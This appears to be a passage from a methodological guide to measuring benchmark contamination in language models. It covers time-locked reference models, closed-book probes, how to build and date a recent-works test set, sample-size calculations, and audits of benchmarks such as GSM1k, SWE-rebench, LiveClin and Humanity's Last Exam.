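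Talkie-1930, the strongest of the old-text models, needs 13 billion parameters to match the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag. To find out why, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text, and it did better on average. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the difference, so missing knowledge of the modern world explains only part of it. Poor scans probably explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

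Even these cutoffs are too late for the classics. TypewriterLM's training text runs from 1700 to 1913, so it covers the years when people first read and reviewed Austen and Dickens. Talkie-1930 would be a cleaner reference for *1984*, which it can't have been trained on unless a copy leaked into its corpus. A researcher could compare its scores on *1984* and a 2025 novel, since it should have been trained on neither. But the 2025 novel's language and setting would be less familiar to Talkie than to a current model, so the comparison would probably exaggerate how hard the newer book is.

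### Guessing economic growth from a date

*Reading or Remembering?* combines a closed-book probe with time-locked models. For each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only the date, such as the third quarter of 2014, and asked whether the first published figure for US economic growth was above or below 2%. An AUC of 0.5 means that a model favours "above" no more strongly for quarters with high growth than for the others.

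| Model | Could it know the outcomes? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A simple rule based on earlier growth | No | 0.45 |
| ChronoGPT, using the version from the year before each answer became public | No | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 version | Only those up to 2011 | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 version | Nearly all | 0.64 |
| Seven modern open models | Nearly all | 0.66–0.83 |

The 2011 version of ChronoGPT scored 0.64, matching the 2024 version, even though about half of the outcomes came after its training cutoff. Some of that score could come from memory of the earlier quarters, but the model still scored 0.60 on the 2012–2024 quarters. The 2015 version scored 0.66 on the 37 quarters after its cutoff.

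A model can beat 0.5 without any information about the future because strong and weak quarters come in runs. If it by chance associates growth with a run of years that did have strong growth, it gets many answers right at once. A hundred quarters therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent questions. Someone using 0.5 as the baseline might have concluded that ChronoGPT's 2011 version had memorized data from the following decade.

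Six of the seven modern models still beat the date-matched version of ChronoGPT after a correction for seven comparisons. This is good evidence that they have memorized something about which years had strong growth. There were too few years with both strong and weak quarters to tell whether the models have memorized individual quarters.

The evidence is weaker in the comparison with ChronoGPT's 2024 version, whose training text could also cover nearly all the outcomes. The modern models led it by 0.02 to 0.19, but none of those leads remained statistically significant after the correction. So the study doesn't show whether the larger models memorized more than a small one trained on text from the same years.

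Another probe shows why reference models are useful. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models the date of an interest-rate change and asked whether the committee had raised or lowered rates. Versions of DatedGPT that couldn't have known the answers reached an AUC of 0.79 on 31 changes. The researchers couldn't explain this, and they drew no conclusions about memory from the modern models' scores of 0.64 to 0.95.

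They also checked whether memory improved forecasts when the models read the committee's documents. Estimates of economic growth made using models that could know the outcomes had errors between 0.9% larger and 3.4% smaller than those made using the date-matched ChronoGPT. With only 50 quarters to test, the comparison could not reliably detect improvements smaller than about 9% to 13%. The models may therefore have remembered the outcomes without this improving the forecasts, or the improvement may have been too small to detect.

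### Old-text models on historical questions

A model trained on old text should have its best chance on questions about its own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Models had to restore missing sentences, answer questions from old textbooks, and write passages as a particular kind of author might have, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s.

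They scored the models in two ways. For models that anyone can download, they measured whether the model gave a higher probability to the authentic answer than to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie-1930 won every category:

| Likelihood scoring | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 (base model) | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

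The results reversed when models wrote their own answers and a Claude model judged them:

| Free answers | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 (chat version) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie's chat version beat GPT-4o and Qwen only at writing in context. GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of it in all three categories. GPT-6 Astra also matched the style of the intended date more closely, as a separate program dated its answers an average of 4 years too late, compared with 12.6 years for Talkie's. Training only on old text doesn't seem to teach a model to tell the 1840s from the 1920s. Talkie's writing was still somewhat harder than GPT-6 Astra's to tell from authentic historical text, scoring 32.1 out of 100 against 23.7.

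Much of the reversal probably occurs because the methods measure different things. Style strongly affects the probability of a long answer, so a model trained on modern text may prefer a modern-sounding wrong answer to an authentic one. Qwen scored 10.8% on missing text, which is worse than random choice. Writing an answer requires following complicated instructions, which Talkie does poorly. Talkie's win shows that it is better at predicting which words were likely at the time, but is little evidence of its ability to reason.

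Familiarity could affect either result. Underwood and colleagues avoided famous authors and asked four modern models to restore obscure names removed from 60 passages. The models failed in all 240 attempts. How well they picked the right name from a list for a given book was also unrelated to their scores on questions about that book. This is good evidence that memory of the texts did little to help those four models, though GPT-6 Astra wasn't one of them.

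Talkie has more opportunity to benefit, because its cutoff comes after nearly every text in the benchmark. Underwood and colleagues took many of their sources from a collection of Harvard Library books published by the Institutional Data Initiative, and Levine and colleagues credit the same organisation's work in describing how they gathered Talkie's corpus. Talkie may well have trained on some of the books in the test, and part of its lead in likelihood could come from familiarity with them.

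## How is a recent test set built?

A test set of recent works prevents a model's familiarity with the works from affecting its score, so evaluators don't have to estimate that effect and subtract it. Most of the effort in building the set goes into proving that each work is new and keeping the questions comparable with those on older works.

The steps below follow a hypothetical test planned for December 2026. It has 400 questions, two on each of 50 books and 150 papers that first became public in the past few months. With each question, the models get the paper or a chapter of the book.

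### 1. Set the earliest date

The tester looks up the stated cutoff of every model tested and uses the latest one. In the example, this is Claude Sonnet 5.5's, at the end of June 2026. A two-month margin makes 1 September the earliest publication date allowed, which leaves works from September, October and November.

The margin guards against vague or wrong dates. Developers often give only a month for the training cutoff, and the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot can use newer text than the pretraining corpus. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark contamination worsened sharply within a month, both in this later training and in base models.

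A model's release date is a stricter limit than its training cutoff. A model can't have trained on text written after its release, unless the developer later updates it under the same name. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub and flags any result that includes reports older than the model's release. Using the release date leaves a shorter period to draw works from.

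Works too recent for one generation of models to have trained on may soon be in the training data of newer models. *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand research papers, uses papers from 2024 as its test set. Gemini 3 Pro has a stated cutoff of January 2025, so it could have trained on nearly all of them.

### 2. Choose the sources

A good source publishes many new works, dates them clearly and covers a range of subjects. ArXivMath, described in *Beyond Benchmarks*, is a set of research questions drawn each month from the previous month's mathematics papers. *LiveMedBench* (2026) collects clinical cases every week from online medical communities.

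In the example, the tester takes every tenth title from publishers' autumn catalogues and from lists of new papers. The tester avoids simply picking the books that got the most attention, which would be easier, because those books also have the most reviews. The tester can also apply a fixed rule to an old catalogue to choose older works in the same way.

### 3. Find out when each work first became public

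Books and journal articles often become public before their official publication date. A paper may have appeared earlier as a preprint, a thesis chapter or a conference talk. A novel may have appeared earlier in instalments, in another country, or as a short story. Reviewers also get advance copies, so plot summaries of a novel that went on sale in September may have been online in May.

For each paper, the tester takes the date of the first version from the version history, then searches for the title and a distinctive sentence. Acknowledgements often mention earlier talks and drafts. For each book, the tester checks the copyright page and looks for the earliest review. An earlier mention of the work counts if it reveals enough to help answer the questions, as a conference abstract that gives the main result would, but not a title in a programme.

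It is easy to make the mistake of dating a paper by its latest version instead of its first. In *Sci-MMR* (2026), a benchmark of scientific reasoning, 128 of the 235 questions use papers whose "latest release or version" is from 2026. A paper first posted in 2023 and revised in 2026 would be counted among these.

Large collections need an automatic check for earlier versions of their papers. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether models can identify a paper's authors, which required papers the models hadn't seen. The researchers collected about 25,000 papers dated January 2024 to October 2025 and removed those whose title or abstract closely matched a preprint posted on arXiv before 2024. This check can miss drafts on other preprint servers or personal websites, so they also examined 200 of the remaining papers by hand. They found an earlier public version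 of one (0.5%).

An observed rate of one in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8%. In the example, a 2.8% rate would mean 5 or 6 works and about 11 questions. Even if familiarity raised a model's accuracy on those questions by 20 points, its overall score would rise by only about half a point. Missing a few preprints therefore does little harm, although applying a wrong rule to every paper could do a lot of harm.

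### 4. Exclude works that restate old material

A recently published work can have old content, so the tester leaves out new translations, anniversary editions, textbooks, surveys and retellings of well-known stories.

Almost every scholarly paper repeats some earlier work, so each question taken from a recent paper also needs a check that its answer is new. ArXivMath drops a question if Gemini 3.1 Pro, after reading the full paper, judges that someone could infer the answer from the earlier work the paper cites. It also drops papers that mention using AI in the research, which makes it less likely that a tested model helped produce the result.

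Suppose one of the 150 papers is about Searle's Chinese room. The tester excludes it if it defends a reply that philosophers have discussed since 1980, but keeps it if it makes a new objection to that reply, and then asks about the objection.

### 5. Write questions that need the work

To answer a good question for this test, a model has to follow the new paper's argument. One example is "Which premise of the standard reply does the author's second example put in doubt?" A question like "What does the Chinese room argument conclude?" is a bad choice because a model can answer it without reading the paper.

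Another option is to put everything the model needs into the question. ArXivMath does this with questions based on abstracts, such as requests for an exact formula. Abstracts often leave out technical conditions, so Gemini also checks the full paper and adds any missing ones to the question.

### 6. Have a second person answer

A second reader gets the same text and question, but not the answer. If the two readers disagree, the tester either discards the question or corrects it and tries it on a new reader.

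Checking new questions reveals many faults. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,108 new school mathematics problems and had other people solve them. They discarded every problem on which the two answers differed, a third of the total. After earlier checks had removed many questions from *Sci-MMR*, expert reviewers rejected 25 of the remaining 260.

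The second reader may get a hard question wrong, so this step removes some good hard questions along with the faulty ones. The check has to be equally strict for recent and older works, or one group will be easier. The second reader's answers also provide a human score for each group.

### 7. Check for guessing and leaked answers

The tester next runs a closed-book probe on every question. The models should do little better than guessing on recent works. If they do much better, they may be able to infer the answers from the questions alone, or some works may be older than they seem.

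A single correct answer means little because it could be a lucky guess. Three models guessing independently on four-option questions would all be right 1 time in 64, or on about 6 of the 400 questions.

The tester shows each question and its options to people who haven't read the work, and drops the question if they can guess the answer, whether the work is old or new. Dropping every question that models answer without the text would bias the comparison with older works. Models may already know those works, so this filter would remove the questions on which familiarity helps. The tester still records how models score without the text, but uses those scores only to identify recent works whose dates need another check.

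The tester also searches the web for the questions. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has a language model sort the results into four grades:

- the question and its correct answer both appear
- the question appears without the correct answer
- the page has enough information to work out the answer
- the page doesn't help

The first two grades suggest that someone copied the question. The third grade is normal for a published paper, because the paper itself contains the answer, but it matters here if the page is older than 1 September.

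### 8. Switch off search tools

A model that can search the web may find the paper, a review of it or the answer key. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls this "search-time contamination" and notes that it inflates scores even on benchmarks that were uncontaminated when built. For this reason, the MathArena team gives models no tools on ArXivMath, although it acknowledges that people often use search in practice.

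If the task requires reading other literature, the tester can supply a fixed library. This avoids relying on a date-filtered web search, which can let later information through because pages are edited and dates are unreliable. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that propose research ideas. It disabled internet access, gave every system the same offline database built from 4.7 million papers, and hid the paper whose idea the system was supposed to anticipate.

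### 9. Record dates item by item

The tester records when the work behind each question first became public, the evidence for that date, and when the question was written. The tester also records the exact model version and test date for each result.

Later testers can use these records to work out which questions are still recent. With the same two-month margin, testers of a model whose cutoff is the end of July 2026 would have to exclude September's works, about a third of the set. If the cutoff were the end of September, they would have to exclude the whole set. LiveMathematicianBench, which draws on new mathematics papers, reports accuracy by month, so readers can choose the months that are recent enough for a particular model.

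### Should people or models write the questions?

Having experts write test questions is slow and expensive. For *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to turn medical case reports into multiple-choice questions, which 239 physicians then checked. The checking alone took 1,772 hours, or roughly an hour per case, and cost about $42,000. Wang and colleagues found that drafting with o3 and having physicians check the questions cost less than having physicians write everything, and produced harder questions.

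Using a model to write questions affects the measurement in at least two ways. Its rewording can weaken recall, as the theorem questions in *Test of Time* suggest, so a comparison may find a smaller gain from familiarity than it would with questions closer to the original wording. The test may also favour the model that wrote it. In LiveClin, o3 wrote the questions, criticised them, screened out weak ones and translated them for the physicians. It was also tested on them and scored among the best models. If o3 misunderstood a case and the physicians missed the error, the answer key would contain that error and o3 would get credit for repeating it.

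There is some evidence that this advantage isn't always large. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and filtered the ArXivMath questions but scored 66.4% on them, slightly below GPT-5.4's 67.0%. On mathematics contests written by people, Gemini was ahead, 85.8% to 82.3%. ArXivMath has only 103 questions, though, so Gemini could still have gained a few points from writing them.

For the example, people should write all the questions if the budget allows. If not, a model that isn't being tested can draft them and people can check them. The same writers should cover both recent and older works, using only the text in front of them. Otherwise, a writer who knows an older book well may choose a standard exam question whose answer the models could recall.

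### Why include older works?

A score of 58% on the recent questions could mean that the model struggles with unfamiliar works or that the questions are hard. To tell these apart, the tester needs a second set of questions, written to the same specification, about works published well before every model's cutoff.

Comparing the score with an existing benchmark is a poor substitute. *ANCHOR-RE* (Ming, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that extracts relationships, such as drug interactions, from biomedical text. On 100 articles from 2026, 69% of a sample of the relationships the system reported were correct. On three older benchmarks, its F1 scores ranged from 0.676 to 0.941. Unlike the 69%, F1 also penalizes missed relationships, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the system did worse on new articles.

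Even when two test sets use the same measure, scores can differ because the tasks were selected differently. Badertdinov and colleagues found that all seven models they compared scored lower on SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified, some by only about 2 points. DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 version had the largest gap, solving 39.7% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks but only 21.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. The researchers suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the older scores. But people removed unsolvable tasks from SWE-bench Verified by hand, while SWE-rebench selects its tasks automatically, and the researchers warn that some may be unsolvable or badly described. The same model scored 21.7% on SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025, which went through the same automatic process, so the gap between older and newer tasks shrinks from about 18 points to 0.4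 when both groups come from SWE-rebench.

In the example, the older arm has 400 questions on 50 books and 150 papers from September to November 2022. The tester picks these works from that autumn's catalogues and lists by the same rule used for the recent works, and matches the two sets by subject and length. Using the old catalogues avoids choosing only works that people still read, so many of the older works will be obscure. The comparison therefore estimates the gain on a typical work from 2022. The gain on a famous novel could be much larger.

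### GSM1k: matching new problems to an old test

The best-known matched comparison is GSM1k, a set of mathematics problems that Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 to check scores on GSM8K, a public test from 2021. GSM8K itself was the older set, so the comparison measured the effect of familiarity with its problems. The example above uses new questions about old works, so it measures familiarity with the works instead.

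People wrote every GSM1k problem without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with the same number of solution steps. After the checks, 1,375 problems remained. Zhang and colleagues then removed 170 more so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205.

They checked the match in three ways:

- People saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
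- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which Zhang and colleagues chose as models unaffected by GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

The odd-one-out test shows that the problems look alike, but not that they are equally hard. The timed test measures difficulty more directly, but with 14 people it can't rule out that GSM1k is somewhat harder. The two older models were weak at mathematics, so their scores on the two test sets could not have differed much even if one set were harder.

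The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k's new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Most Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, whatever their size. If GSM1k were simply harder, other models with similar GSM8K scores should have done worse on it too.

Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so its original score was inflated but still reflected some real ability. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K problems tended to drop more, though there were exceptions. One Mistral-based model dropped a lot despite assigning the problems a fairly low probability, perhaps because its developers had trained it on similar solutions. The Llemma models hardly dropped, even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems.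 A matched comparison can therefore reveal an inflated score without identifying the cause.

### How many questions are enough?

The number of questions depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect. Let *p* be the typical accuracy, *n* the number of questions in each arm and *d* the difference between the arms. The standard error of the difference is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. This requires *d* to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives:

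*n* = 2 × 2.8² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

At 60% accuracy, detecting a 10-point difference takes 2 × 7.84 × 0.24/0.01, or about 376 questions in each arm.

| Difference to detect (points) | Questions in each arm |
|---|---|
| 20 | 94 |
| 10 | 376 |
| 5 | 1,505 |
| 3 | 4,181 |

Puzzling-Bench has 56 recent puzzles. On a set of that size, a score of 60% has a standard error of 6.5 points, and a comparison between two such sets could reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more.

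Adding older questions can partly make up for a shortage of recent ones. With 250 recent questions, a test would need about 760 older ones to detect a 10-point difference. With fewer than about 188 recent questions, no number of older ones would be enough.

The tester also has to draft more questions than the test needs. About 65% of the GSM1k problems passed the checks, and at that rate 400 questions would require about 615 drafts. ArXivMath keeps only about 30 of every 200 candidates, a rate that would require nearly 2,700 drafts.

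Questions about the same work provide less information than questions about different works, because a model that misunderstands a paper may get every question about it wrong. For *n* questions in total, with *m* per work and a correlation of *ρ* between results on the same work, the effective number of questions is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). If *ρ* is 0.1, the example's 400 questions on 200 works are equivalent to about 364 independent questions. Ten questions on each of 40 works would be equivalent to only about 211, and the smallest detectable difference would rise from about 10 to 13 points.

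Running a model several times doesn't replace adding more questions. SWE-rebench runs each model five times, and GPT-4.1 fell from 31.1% on the January tasks to 26.7% on those from March and April. The drop is large relative to the reported standard errors, 0.79 and 1.09, but these measure only how much the score varies between runs on the same tasks. The published percentages imply about 117 tasks in the first group and 105 in the second. If we also account for the choice of tasks, the standard error of the difference is roughly 5 points, so the 4.4-point drop could easily be chance.

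### LiveBench, SWE-rebench and LiveClin

White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, combined many kinds of questions into one regularly updated benchmark. It differs from SWE-rebench and LiveClin in how it carries out the steps above:

| | LiveBench | SWE-rebench | LiveClin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Recent contests, papers, news, films and datasets, plus newly generated puzzles | GitHub bug reports and their fixes | Medical case reports from the first half of 2025 |
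| Date used | Release of the source | Creation of the bug report and fix | Journal publication |
| Questions | Written by people or generated by programs | Original bug reports | Written by o3 |
| Check on answers | Automatic scoring against known answers | Tests must fail before the original fix and pass after it | Screening by o3, then by physicians |
| Older comparison | Earlier versions of the benchmark | Earlier months | Older case reports |
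| Size | 1,000 questions | 294 tasks in 2025, 860 by June 2026 | 1,407 cases with 6,605 questions |
| Updates | About a sixth of the questions each month | New batches of tasks | Twice a year |

LiveBench covers the widest range of skills, but its first version included contest problems up to 11 months old, with changed wording and answer order. The first update added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 of 1,000. White and colleagues report that model rankings barely changed between versions, with rank correlations above 0.997. This is weak evidence that new questions rank models the same way, because most questions stayed the same. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, reports that LiveBench had grown from 18 tasks to 21 datasets by 2026.

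SWE-rebench has the clearest dates, since GitHub records when each bug report appeared. Automatic checks cut about 450,000 proposed code changes to 21,336 usable tasks, from which Badertdinov and colleagues chose 294 for the benchmark. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes a later update with 110 tasks from March to May 2026. These can be added to a larger pool, but they are too few to detect a 10-point drop on their own.

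New bug reports can concern old software. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists many tasks from SymPy, pandas and Astropy, whose code has been public for years. A model can't have memorised the new fix, but it may know the surrounding code well. SWE-rebench therefore protects better against contamination than against familiarity with the project.

LiveClin has the most thorough human checking of the three and the most useful comparison with older cases. Wang and colleagues put older case reports through the same process and found that GPT-5's accuracy on whole cases was as high as 45.0% on older reports and nearly 10 points lower on those published after its cutoff. They attribute the drop to contamination and outdated medical knowledge, but this comparison can't separate the two. A case can also appear in a preprint or conference report before its journal publication date.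 Claude Fable 5 has a January 2026 cutoff, so case reports from early 2025 now belong in the older group for that model.

### Reporting checklist

A report on a recent test set should include:

- each model's exact version, stated cutoff and release date, and the date of the test
- the earliest date allowed for sources, including the margin
- the rule for choosing works, and how many works the tester rejected and why
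- each work's first public date and the evidence for it
- who wrote the questions, and whether any model that wrote, filtered, translated or graded them was also under test
- the number of questions left after each check, and the second readers' scores
- closed-book scores beside the score expected from guessing, and the results of the web searches
- the text and tools available to the models
- how the tester matched the older arm, including any differences that remain
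- scores for both arms, with the number of questions and works in each and an uncertainty interval for the difference
- the smallest difference the test could reliably detect

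## How can a recent test set be made hard and kept unseen?

Choosing new works keeps familiarity from inflating scores, but it doesn't make the questions hard. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, which took place after its December 2025 cutoff, and Claude Fable 5 scored 98% on DTBench's mostly original questions. If every model scores 98% on a test, the test can't rank them or show much of any gain from familiarity.

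A low score may not mean much either, because the questions could be obscure or the answer key wrong. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions collected from nearly 1,000 experts. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports. A specialist in bird anatomy may know the answer at once, but other people may be unable to work it out however long they think.

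### Timing expert solvers

The most direct way to check difficulty is to have people try the questions. In the test planned for December 2026, the tester could give each question and its text to three people who know the field, and record their answers and how long they take.

| Result | Likely meaning | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| All three are right within two minutes | Easy | Keeps only a few of these |
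| Two are right after half an hour | Hard but fair | Keeps it |
| One knows at once and the others never get it | Obscure | Adds the missing fact to the question |
| All three agree on an answer that isn't in the key | Wrong key | Checks the key again |
| All three give different answers | Unclear, or too hard for them | Asks the writer to defend the answer |

Three attempts at each of 800 questions across the two arms would take 1,200 hours, at half an hour per attempt. LiveClin paid its physicians about $24 an hour, and at that rate the work would cost about $29,000. Three attempts are enough to spot a suspicious question but too few to measure its difficulty precisely, so comparisons between the arms should use averages over hundreds of questions.

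### Putting both arms on one scale

If the same people answer the older and recent questions, their scores show how much harder one arm is. A standard way to calculate this is the Rasch model, which gives each solver an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*:

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

The log-odds of a correct answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), then equal *θ* − *b*. When the same solvers take both arms, *θ* cancels out and the change in their log-odds is the change in difficulty. Here is a hypothetical result, with log-odds in brackets:

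| | Older arm | Recent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers | 70% (0.85) | 60% (0.41) |
| Model, observed | 80% (1.39) | 62% (0.49) |
| Model, expected from difficulty alone | | 72% (0.94) |

The experts' log-odds fall by 0.44. Taking 0.44 from the model's 1.39 gives an expected score of 72% on the recent arm. The model's actual score fell by 18 points, so difficulty accounts for 8 of them and 10 remain. With 400 questions per arm and one expert answer to each, chance variation in the experts' scores alone puts a standard error of about 3 points on the 72%. (This shortcut treats every question in an arm as equally hard. A full analysis would estimate each one separately.)

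The remaining 10 points can be attributed to the models' familiarity with the older works only if the experts are equally unfamiliar with both sets of works, and if whatever makes the recent works harder for people makes them equally harder for models. A scholar who has taught *Emma* for twenty years would not meet the first condition. Little-read books from 2022 should come much closer to meeting it.

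If nobody has time to take both arms, two groups can take one each, along with a shared block of questions. Suppose the first group scores 70% on the older arm and 75% on the shared block, while the second scores 60% on the recent arm and 65% on the shared block. The groups' scores differ by 0.44 in log-odds on the arms and by 0.48 on the shared block, so the second group was weaker and the arms are about equally hard.

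Models can also serve as common solvers, and their answers cost much less. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes a table showing which of 19 models solved which of 1,792 HLE questions. Only 39% of the cells are filled in, but a Rasch model can be fitted despite the gaps. However, a question the models have memorised would look easy in such data, so adjusting for difficulty would also remove the familiarity gain that the tester wants to measure. For a comparison by date, the difficulty scale should come from people, or from models equally exposed to both arms.

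### Questions that need several parts of a long work

A question can be hard without being obscure if the solver has to combine distant passages. For a new novel, the tester might ask which of a housekeeper's statements in chapter 3 contradicts a letter in chapter 21. To check that the question requires both chapters, the tester gives some readers only chapter 3 and others only chapter 21. If either group can answer, the question needs rewriting.

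These questions would require the whole text, but the planned test supplies one chapter per book. Longer texts are also harder in themselves, as NoCha's story collections showed, so the older and recent books need to be similar in length. Familiarity with a book might also help more on these questions than on questions about a single page, because a model whose training covered the plot has less to find in the text.

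### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) rejected questions that existing models could answer. It tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tested text-only questions on two more OpenAI models. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers then chose the final set from these.

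The four main models used to filter questions scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes these low scores as "partially by design". It also reports scores for models not used in the filter, including 13.4% for o3-mini and 8.5% for DeepSeek-R1, both on text-only questions, and 3.0% for Grok 2. The models differ in ability, so these scores don't show how large the filter's effect was.

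Keeping only the questions that one model fails lowers that model's score more than the score of an equally good model. For example, two equally good models each answer 500 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and 350 of those are the same questions. If the tester keeps only the 500 that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 150 out of 500, or 30%. In practice the first model would score a little above zero, because models don't give the same answer every time.

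Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates have a wrong answer key and the other 950 are sound. A model that answers 90% of the sound questions correctly fails 95 of them. It also "fails" nearly all of the faulty ones, say 47, because its answers don't match the wrong key. Faulty questions then make up a third of the questions kept. With a model that answers 98% of the sound questions correctly, they make up 71%, so the method gets worse as models improve. OpenAI found the same concentration of faults among the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 often failed, although three engineers had reviewed every task when the company built the benchmark.

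A filter would also distort the comparison between older and recent works. Filtering both groups would introduce the same bias as dropping questions that models answer without the text, while filtering only the recent group would make that group harder. Using solver times instead avoids both problems.

### What audits of Humanity's Last Exam found

HLE's reviewers did not have to verify each answer in full. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question. Based on published literature, the research organisation FutureHouse later concluded that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading.

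The builders' own estimates are lower than FutureHouse's. They had students from leading US universities solve 200 questions in full, fixed the kinds of fault this revealed, and repeated the exercise on another 200. They put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%, with a sampling uncertainty of about 5 points either way. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found about 18%, or 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between these estimates and FutureHouse's may therefore come from how many experts must object before a question is flagged.

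In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle 689. The revised and unsettled questions make up nearly three quarters of the test, but not all of them had wrong answers. Many revisions fixed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and most of the unsettled questions needed expertise or evidence that the reviewers lacked.

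In one faulty question, a language model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each word. The task was to say how often the second model would accept a word if both were the same model. The answer key had "less than always", because computer chips round numbers slightly differently between calculations. In theory the answer is "always", but a model that gave this answer was marked wrong.

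Zhai and colleagues ran models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, after revision | Corrected questions, original | Corrected questions, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

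"Corrected questions" here are those where the question or its answer changed. Scores on them rose by about 30 to 40 points, which raised overall scores by about 8 to 12 points, so they must make up roughly a quarter of the set. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on the corrected questions than on the whole test, as we would expect if many of these questions were fairly easy and had passed the filter only because their answer keys were wrong.

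The size of the gain is less certain because the reviewers consulted models' answers while checking and revising, which may have biased some new answer keys towards the answers models tend to give. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the faults mainly affected how hard the test looked.

### Unsolved problems as test questions

Unsolved problems are useful even when the question is old, because there is no published answer for a model to recall. A model may have seen the question hundreds of times in training, along with failed attempts at it, and still have to find the answer.

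In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test this way from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions and kept those that were at least two years old, had many views and votes, and had no answers at all. Language models then removed questions that looked unclear or too easy, which left 7,685, and human reviewers picked 500. The topics range from mathematics to identifying a half-remembered science-fiction book, so some questions are obscure as well as hard.

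Grading is the main difficulty when there is no answer key. Nie and colleagues had models check the answers because they expected checking to be easier than solving. The best model passed this check on 15% of the questions, or about 75, but the researchers warn that automatic checkers are often wrong, so an answer that passes only qualifies for human review. Someone may also have answered a question on another website, and a model could then recall that answer.

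Mathematical answers are easier to check if the proof is in a language such as Lean, where a program verifies each step. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about the limits of efficient computation, which OpenAI released in October 2026 along with a Lean version. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but they don't have to check every line of the argument.

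Even an unsolved problem can have an unpublished solution. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports a dispute over the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. The proof is correct either way, but a tester would have to settle the dispute before using it as evidence of the model's unaided ability.

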